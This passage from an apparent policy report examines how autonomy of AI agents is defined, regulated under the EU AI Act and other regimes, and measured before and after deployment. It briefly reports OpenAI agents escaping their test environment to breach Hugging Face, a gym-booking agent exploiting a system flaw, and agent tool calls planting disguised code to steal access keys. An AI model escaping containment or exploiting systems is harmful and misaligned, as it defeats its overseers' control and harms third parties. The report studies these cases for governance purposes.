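Part of this dispute comes from differing definitions. The read-only coding agent in the previous section is at level 5 under Feng and colleagues' definition. It is not fully autonomous under Adewumi and colleagues' definition, because the engineers set its goal, or under Mitchell and colleagues', because it cannot run new code. An agent that writes and runs code inside a sandbox is harder to classify. It seems to fall outside Mitchell and colleagues' ban because the sandbox is a predefined constraint. However, they describe the top level in their table simply as a model that creates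 and executes new code, which would cover many ordinary coding agents.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a closed environment can reliably contain an agent. OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and breached Hugging Face. A developer who relies on Feng and colleagues' exception should therefore try to break the containment before trusting it.

The exception would not cover the refund agent in normal service, because its job is to pay people in the outside world. But the retailer could run it at level 5 in a copy of the shop, with invented customers and no real money, to see what it does when nobody steps in.

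## How law and official standards treat autonomy

The private tier schemes and Singapore's framework are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose, so a tool that a person supervises closely can be high-risk even when an agent that works alone is not.

### Sorting by purpose in the EU

A system can be high risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety check, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the system's developer, describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

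Suppose the retailer sells to customers in the EU. The refund agent pays most claims without asking anyone, but it isn't high risk because Annex III doesn't list shop refunds. It still wouldn't be high risk if the retailer removed both caps and let it settle the larger claims. Transparency rules that have applied since August 2026 would still require that customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

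Suppose the retailer also has a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool can't contact or reject anyone, and a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision. The tool is still high risk because its purpose is recruitment. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

There is good reason to treat refunds and candidate rankings differently, since a wrong refund costs the retailer about $40, while an unfair ranking could deny someone a job without the recruiter noticing. But the same rule also treats a refund agent with a $100 cap like one with no cap.

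### The draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

In its draft, the European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve the output. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

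Human involvement can matter indirectly, because the Act exempts a system with a listed purpose if it does only one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed folders
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
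- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

A program that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for could qualify for an exemption, but one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" probably could not, because the label is a judgement about the case. A system is also ineligible if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their reliability or performance at work. The retailer's ranking tool would almost certainly be ineligible on both grounds.

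The draft also covers systems made of several agents. Suppose the retailer replaced its ranking tool with three agents. One converts CVs into a standard format, another compares them with the job description, and a third drafts invitations to interview. The first agent alone might count as performing a narrow procedural task. But the Commission would treat all three as one high-risk system, because their linked actions serve a single high-risk purpose. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. A part can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and does not materially influence decisions about individuals.

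General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not intend a particular use. Under the draft, an agent that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high risk unless the provider consistently excludes the listed uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent doing it, such as screening job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems are high risk, and warns that it may set a demanding standard for providers.

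A deployer can also take on the provider's legal obligations by changing a system's purpose. If the provider had properly excluded recruitment and the retailer used its assistant to rank applicants anyway, those obligations could pass to the retailer.

### Dates and missing standards

The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The postponed dates for high-risk systems, however, became law on 27 July 2026, when an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

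These dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, although late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

A provider that launches a high-risk system before the relevant date generally has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. The retailer could therefore buy a ranking tool in 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk requirements applying, as long as the design stayed much the same.

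### Where the Act does count autonomy

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category. The Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them, so the ordinary rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

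The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system requires that it be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The definition does not rank those levels, so it helps determine whether the Act applies but not how strictly. The refund agent and the ranking tool both meet the definition.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider how autonomously a type of system acts, and whether a person can override it, before adding a use to Annex III. But a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, so the Commission couldn't use this power to add shop refunds, however autonomous refund agents became.

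The Act gives autonomy more weight in its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many systems. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for serious harm on a large scale, have extra duties to manage that risk. Point (e) of Annex XIII lists a model's level of autonomy and access to tools among the criteria for designating such models, and the European Commission says these factors can be decisive. The code of practice that providers can sign to help them comply also covers models' autonomous capabilities and use in agents.

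"Autonomy" here is closer to capability, because the Commission assesses the model, often before any deployer has decided what the model may do alone. If the retailer required employees to approve every refund, the model's status would not change.

In October 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents involving their agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Some argue that it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model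 left the test environment and affected the EU market.

The dispute matters because a highly capable agent can do damage before its developer has chosen a purpose for it or offered it to anyone. If the lawyers are right, even the part of the Act that gives the most weight to autonomy would not cover an agent that escapes during testing.

### The US standards initiative

The United States has taken a voluntary approach with the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, launched in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: helping industry develop agent standards and supporting US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. None of these involves grading agents by autonomy.

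An earlier CAISI request for information on agent security did set a boundary based on action-space, focusing on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The refund agent would meet this test even if an employee approved every payment, because the money still leaves the retailer's account. The read-only coding agent would not meet it, although it works alone. The test is a sensible starting point for security because an attacker gains more from an agent that can change things, but it could miss a read-only agent that leaks confidential data.

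The law firm Pillsbury reported that opportunities for public participation would close in March and April 2026. At the launch, NIST promised to announce research and guidelines in the following months. Such standards could still affect companies that don't have to follow them, for instance if large customers wrote them into contracts.

### Financial regulators

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), directly takes autonomy into account in its final guidelines on AI risk management, issued on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents. They set out what supervisors expect and are not legislation.

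The November 2025 draft based risk assessments on impact, complexity and reliance on the AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The financial industry association ASIFMA (2026) objected to using complexity as a main factor, arguing that risk comes from how an institution uses AI, how much it relies on the technology and what the effects could be. For example, a complicated model that suggests marketing slogans can do less damage than a simple one that refuses loans.

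Under the final guidelines, institutions assessing risk should consider the potential consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have granted the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to have a material effect, as with proofreading emails. Systems that make credit or insurance decisions need stricter controls. Each institution decides how best to meet the expectations, so two banks could treat similar agents differently.

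The guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls and capabilities on 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first considers what an agent does. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a company may need authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Autonomy matters once a firm is regulated, because the firm must show that it understands how autonomous its systems are and what controls those systems need. The UK's data protection regulator is also applying existing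 law to consumer agents and plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to Malcolm (2026) in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a binding rule that depends on human involvement, and it predates today's AI agents. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that refused loans by itself could fall under this rule, while one that gave a loan officer background information probably would not. Refusing a $40 refund is unlikely to have a significant enough effect to qualify.

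Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a person nominally makes the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The court considered how much the score influenced the result as well as who made the final decision.

### Purpose or autonomy

Sorting systems by purpose is more predictable than sorting them by autonomy. A provider can check a list of uses before it builds anything, and two assessors are more likely to agree that a tool ranks job applicants than that an agent is at level 3 or level 4. The list also focuses on decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, and a provider can't get around it by adding an approval button.

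The drawback is that agents can cause harm that has little to do with their purpose. The Australian gym agent was supposed to book a class, which no regulator would list as a dangerous use. The presumption in the Commission's draft only partly solves this problem. It would treat a broadly marketed assistant as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring or credit, not because it might exploit a flaw in a booking system. If the provider clearly excluded every listed use, the assistant could leave the high-risk class and still be just as able to exploit the flaw.

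Sorting by autonomy would catch more of these general-purpose agents, because a regulator wouldn't have to predict what each one was for. But it would also catch the read-only coding agent, and deployers could lower an agent's level by having someone routinely click "approve." Providers would also have trouble classifying their agents, since they often don't know how much autonomy their customers will allow.

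A regulator could deal with the coding agent by also considering its action space, as CAISI did in its request for information. That might not be enough for the gym agent, because its permissions didn't show what it could do. Testing the gym agent's capability would be closer to the Act's approach to general-purpose models.

Using both approaches is probably better than choosing one. An agent's purpose is a good guide to who needs legal protection, such as job applicants and borrowers, while its autonomy and action-space are better guides to the controls it needs. A law could keep the EU's list and add a few duties, such as keeping logs and having a reliable off switch, for any agent that makes lasting changes without human approval. The refund agent would then face some legal requirements, but not the same ones as a hiring tool.

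There is little evidence yet on whether either approach reduces harm. The first part of MAS's guidelines takes effect in October 2027, and the EU's requirements for listed uses don't apply until December 2027.

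## Measuring autonomy before deployment

A law or company policy that bases duties on an agent's autonomy would need a way to grade that autonomy before deployment. The published scales define their levels but mostly leave the assessor to decide which level fits a particular agent. Researchers have proposed two methods for assigning a level, one based on reading the agent's code and the other on testing how much help the agent needs. People also often mistake the length of task a model can complete for a measure of autonomy.

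### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose grading an agent without running it, which is cheap and can't cause any damage. Raters read the orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the language model, its tools and its user. They score five attributes, the first two for impact and the other three for oversight:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
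|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
| Human-in-the-loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
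| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters can find many of the answers by searching for particular settings. For example, AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which match the three levels in the fourth row.

In a pilot, three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven never consulted the user. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that a framework's developers strongly influence how people oversee the agents built on it. One exception was Composio, which consistently ran code outside a protective container.

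The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Overall, kappa was 0.64, which counts as substantial agreement. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions.

Actions were hardest to score because AutoGen's settings don't determine everything an agent can do. Developers can write custom tools or add a second framework, so a rater has to find that code and work out what it allows. Raters also found observability difficult to score because they struggled to distinguish logs that inform users from logs that only help developers fix faults.

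The low figure for actions also owes something to how kappa works:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For actions, eight applications ended up in one class and two in another. Raters who guessed in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so a kappa of 0.30 implies that the raters agreed about 78% of the time. The orchestration scores were spread more evenly, with two, five and three applications in the three classes, so chance agreement is 38% and a kappa of 0.67 implies about 80% agreement. These are rough estimates, because they assume each rater used the classes about as often as the final consensus did. If they are right, the raters agreed on actions almost as often as on orchestration, but they could not reliably pick out the few applications with a narrower range of action, which an assessor would need to do.

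Even an attribute with good agreement can be hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team and GraphRAG similarly, as applications in which one sub-agent involves a person but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Yet the consensus scores put GraphRAG in the lowest class for human-in-the-loop and Dream Team in the highest. The person may provide the main input in one and only a fallback in the other, but readers can't tell that from the scores.

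The retailer's refund agent would be in the middle class for actions, because it uses ready-made tools. So would an agent whose only tool looked up the weather. The refund agent might get the highest score for human-in-the-loop, because a rater who read only the orchestration code would miss that the refund tool sends claims above $100 to an employee. IMDA prefers limits that work independently of the model, so an assessor should also read the tools' code and the agent's permissions.

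Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend the method to all open-source AutoGen applications, with AI helping to grade them, and to compare the scores with tests of running agents. Nobody appears to have published such an extension or repeated the pilot. The closest later work is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which reviews agents' code, documentation and tests. It keeps separate records of where agents can act and how developers control those actions, but it doesn't turn these records into an autonomy grade.

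*Soei* (2026) proposes that an assessor grant coding agents levels of autonomy based on test evidence, rather than try to measure how much autonomy they already have. For example, before an agent may hand back edited code without step-by-step approval, its system must verify or flag every claim the agent makes about its work. An agent that releases code unattended also needs a signed record of where each output came from, and it loses the level automatically if its results get worse.

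### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it can't capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help the agent with test tasks. It works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a success threshold and runs the agent without any help. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5.
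2. If it fails, the standby user approves or rejects actions in the next round, as a level 4 user would. The user keeps a record of all the help given.
3. If it fails again, the user also offers advice and preferences, as at level 3. Later rounds add the closer involvement of levels 2 and 1.
4. When the agent passes, the evaluator uses the record of help to decide its level.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, which could be expensive. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level that seems most likely, then reduce the help if the agent passes or increase it if the agent fails.

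Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on 100 difficult past requests, mostly about damaged or missing parcels. The agent succeeds on a request if it makes the same decision as an experienced employee, and the retailer sets the threshold at 90%.

| Round | Help from an employee | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 70% |
| 2 | Approves or rejects the agent's decisions | 85% |
| 3 | Also answers questions about the refund policy | 92% |

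The agent passes in the third round, so it is at level 3. With a threshold of 85% it would have been at level 4, and with 70% at level 5. The level therefore depends on the retailer's choice of threshold as well as the agent's performance, and two companies could give the same agent different levels based on the same results.

Chance also affects the result. Even if the agent's true success rate with advice is 92%, it would get fewer than 90 answers right in about 18% of 100-request tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong, so the retailer should run each request several times.

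The assessment should also cover how the agent reached each decision. Lassiter and Bent give the example of a refund agent that sometimes confirms the return, restocks the item and pays the customer, but at other times only pays the customer. If the retailer checked only the payment, it would count both outcomes as successes.

### The help an agent needs and the help it gets

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. Their evaluation instead measures the least help the agent needs to reach a threshold, so an agent can test as more or less autonomous than it was designed to be.

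This test can give a level that doesn't describe the product in use if the retailer limits the agent's autonomy by design. Suppose the retailer switches to a better model that gets 95% of the difficult requests right without help, but still requires an employee to approve every action. That requirement would put the agent near level 1. To run the first round, the evaluator would have to turn the requirement off, because otherwise the agent would wait for an approval that never came. The agent would then be rated level 5. If the evaluator left the requirement on, the agent would fail the first round, pass the second and be rated level 4.

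Underrating an agent's autonomy is more dangerous than overrating it. A weak agent might run in the background all day with no way to ask for help. If it could pass the test only with a person directing its work, it would get level 1, and a company with light requirements for low levels would barely check it.

Feng and colleagues also want the evaluation to measure how much involvement an agent requests, which would be closer to their definition of autonomy. But an agent can ask for help it doesn't need, or carry on when it should have asked. Their procedure sets the autonomy level by increasing the help until the agent succeeds, so the result still depends on how much help the agent needs. The procedure better fits Lassiter and Bent's definition of autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance.

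The mismatch would matter for the "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level, and a test of how well the agent performs without help cannot show that.

A simple fix would be to report two levels. To find the agent's level by design, the evaluator would first run it exactly as the deployer plans to use it, recording when it asks for help and whether the user can step in. The evaluator would then use the rounds of added help to find the level at which the agent is reliable enough. The refund agent is at about level 4 by design but needs level 3 supervision for difficult requests, so the retailer could make it ask an employee about damaged parcels. If an agent needed less help than its design provided,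 the deployer might be able to remove some approval steps, though it could reasonably keep them for large payments.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A two-hour time horizon means that the agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

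The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model would have a 50% chance of success on a 40-hour task and an 80% chance on a 10-hour task, but a 99% chance only on a task of about 24 minutes. A retailer that can tolerate few mistakes would care most about the last figure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

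Time horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little basis for an upper limit. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

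METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the figure for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour estimate could become as low as 17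 hours or as high as 92.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

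Time horizons measure capability, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they do not show how long agents can act autonomously. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. They also work without human help in every test, so METR varies the difficulty of the tasks but not the degree of supervision. If the retailer required approval for every refund, its model's time horizon would stay the same.

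The refund agent could also work unsupervised for months using a model with a short horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, 100 refund requests that would each take an employee five minutes are five-minute tasks, however long the agent works unsupervised.

METR's main task set consists of self-contained tasks that software can check, so a long time horizon on it doesn't guarantee success on other kinds of work. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

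OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports similar results for the company's own work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen sharply since March, but they are lower than a time horizon of a working week would suggest. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. The retailer would therefore learn much more from its own past requests than from METR's chart.

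### Capability thresholds in safety policies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set thresholds for stronger safeguards at a model's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as AI research or, in Anthropic's case, earning money. Feng and colleagues criticised both companies for this in 2025. An agent that needed a person only to click "approve" would stay below such a threshold.

Anthropic now uses a different threshold for AI research. The company asks whether its AI has accelerated research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's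 use of its own AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

This threshold counts research that people and AI do together, so adding an approval button wouldn't keep a model below it. That largely answers the objection in this case. But the threshold measures the progress of a whole company, so an assessor couldn't use it to decide how closely to supervise a particular agent.

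Developers still have good reason to test what models can do alone, because a deployer can remove an approval step in minutes and an agent that escapes its test environment won't wait for approval. But someone who wanted to misuse a model would willingly approve its actions, so developers should also test it with a little help. The second round of an assisted evaluation does this, which makes the method more useful for setting capability thresholds than for grading autonomy.

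### Choosing measures for a particular agent

Before launch, the retailer could use each kind of evidence for a different decision:

| Evidence | What it could help the retailer decide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code, tools and permissions | Whether any payment can go out without approval, and which level the agent has by design | Whether the running agent finds a way around its limits |
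| Assisted evaluation | Which requests the agent should pass to an employee | Whether employees will help as carefully as the testers did |
| Time horizon | Which models are worth testing | The error rate on refunds, and how much supervision the agent gets |

The retailer should start with the code and permissions, because they are easy to check and a serious gap would make further testing pointless. For example, if the refund tool had no cap, a 92% success rate would not be very reassuring.

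El Filali and Bedar argue that test results should directly determine decisions such as whether to grant an agent more autonomy. The retailer could therefore write down its rule before testing. For instance, the rule might let the agent settle damaged-parcel claims alone once it gets 90% of them right without help on three separate sets of requests. Without a rule set in advance, a manager who had already promised the launch might be tempted to lower the threshold to 85%.

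## Measuring autonomy in everyday use

Tests before launch can show how much freedom an agent has by design and how much help it needs, but not how much freedom people will give it in everyday use. The most detailed study of that question is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as the combined result of the model, the user and the product, so the same model can have more autonomy in one company than in another.

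### Two sources of data

The study's first source is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent worked, whether the user approved each action and when the user interrupted. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, which they can test before release. Users may supervise an agent differently when its mistakes are harder to spot.

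The other source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email. The sample covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, although software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same session, so it judges each one separately. It also can't see the rest of a customer's system. If the retailer had built its refund agent this way, Anthropic could see a call to the refund tool but might not see an employee checking the payment afterwards.

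### How long the agent works

Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median length stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

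The figure then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects the fall came partly from these newcomers and partly from people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The figure can therefore change when different people use the product, even if nobody changes how they supervise it.

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models and agents that divide their work among subagents finish sooner, while more ambitious requests take longer. Anthropic doesn't list a pause for permission among the events that end a turn, so a long turn could include many approvals.

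The measure could misleadingly make the refund agent look far less autonomous than a coding agent that works for 40 minutes while an engineer watches. The refund agent might settle each request in 20 seconds, below Claude Code's median, but no employee sees most of its decisions.

### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. On IMDA's scale, switching to full automatic approval moves the agent from the first degree, where a person approves every action, to the fourth, where a person only observes.

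Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. Anthropic attributes both the more frequent interruptions and the fewer approvals to a change in how people supervise, although the first could suggest less autonomy and the second more. A new user who checks each action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

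The two measures can't sensibly be combined into one score, because the same interruption rate can have different causes. A user who never interrupts may be carefully approving every step or may have left the room, and one who interrupts often may be attentive or may be giving the agent harder work. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Anthropic also uses different units for the two measures, counting approvals by session and interruptions by turn.

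The figures also don't prove that experience makes people more willing to give the agent freedom. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to give the agent more freedom from the start.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, so frequent questions don't necessarily mean good supervision.

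### Scoring risk and autonomy

For the customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude read each tool call with its surrounding context and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it is operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores in between, so it uses them to compare actions rather than as precise measurements. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

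| Cluster of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Planting disguised code to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The monitoring agents work almost alone but can do little damage. The agents that retrieve medical records do what someone has just asked, yet they could expose very private information. A company that set its checks by autonomy alone would examine the monitoring agents closely and the medical ones only lightly. This supports grading human involvement and range of action separately.

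Some of the scores are hard to accept at face value. A risk score of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades with real money, but Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. An average can also hide a few dangerous calls among many harmless ones.

Most calls were low-risk, and few clusters scored high on both scales. Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% as having a human involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible.

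The 73% is probably too high as a measure of visible involvement. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude's judgments that no human was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message that an agent is only analysing can look like an instruction. Claude also had no access to any review that happened later in the customer's own system. Involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, where a mistake might be harder to notice.

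The 0.8% is a share of calls rather than tasks, and amounts to about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. When the refund agent grants a request, it looks up the order, pays the refund and sends an email, so a third of its calls are irreversible. If a coding agent made 199 file edits and then sent one email, it would also have taken one irreversible action, but the share would be 0.5%. Agents that make many small edits supply so much of the sample that the overall percentage is a poor measure of how often a finished task includes an irreversible step.

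### Later measurements

Researchers at Stanford have since published independent figures in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents in public. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. In August, Anthropic reported new figures on approvals in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

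| Measure, for Claude Code | February study | Later figure | Why they are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds (Baumann and colleagues) | Volunteers on public projects, not all users |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes (Baumann and colleagues) | Same reason, and the later figure pools January to September |
| Turns interrupted | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 4.5% (Baumann and colleagues) | The later figure combines new and experienced users |
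| Sessions without manual approval | 20% to over 40%, rising with experience | 25% start with permission checks bypassed (Anthropic) | A user can also change the setting partway through |

Most turns were again short, and a few were very long. Baumann and colleagues found no steady rise in interruptions over the period. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. This may be because Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of a special tool for asking questions, which might miss questions the agent wrote as ordinary text.

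They also counted corrections, rejections and reports of failure that users sent after a turn had ended, which the February study did not count. These followed about 46% of prompts. Interruptions made up less than a tenth of the objections they recorded, so a company that tracked only interruptions would miss most objections. A small language model applied the labels. On 100 test prompts, it agreed with human judges 79% of the time about whether the user was objecting, but only 67% of the time about the exact label. The sample is also biased, because about 16% of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, and a session leaves no record if the developer abandons the agent's work.

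Approval rates will be harder to interpret from now on. By August, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces routine human approval, reviewing each action and blocking those it classifies as dangerous. A rise in automatic approval after August could mean only that users kept the new default, just as many approvals before August came from the old one.

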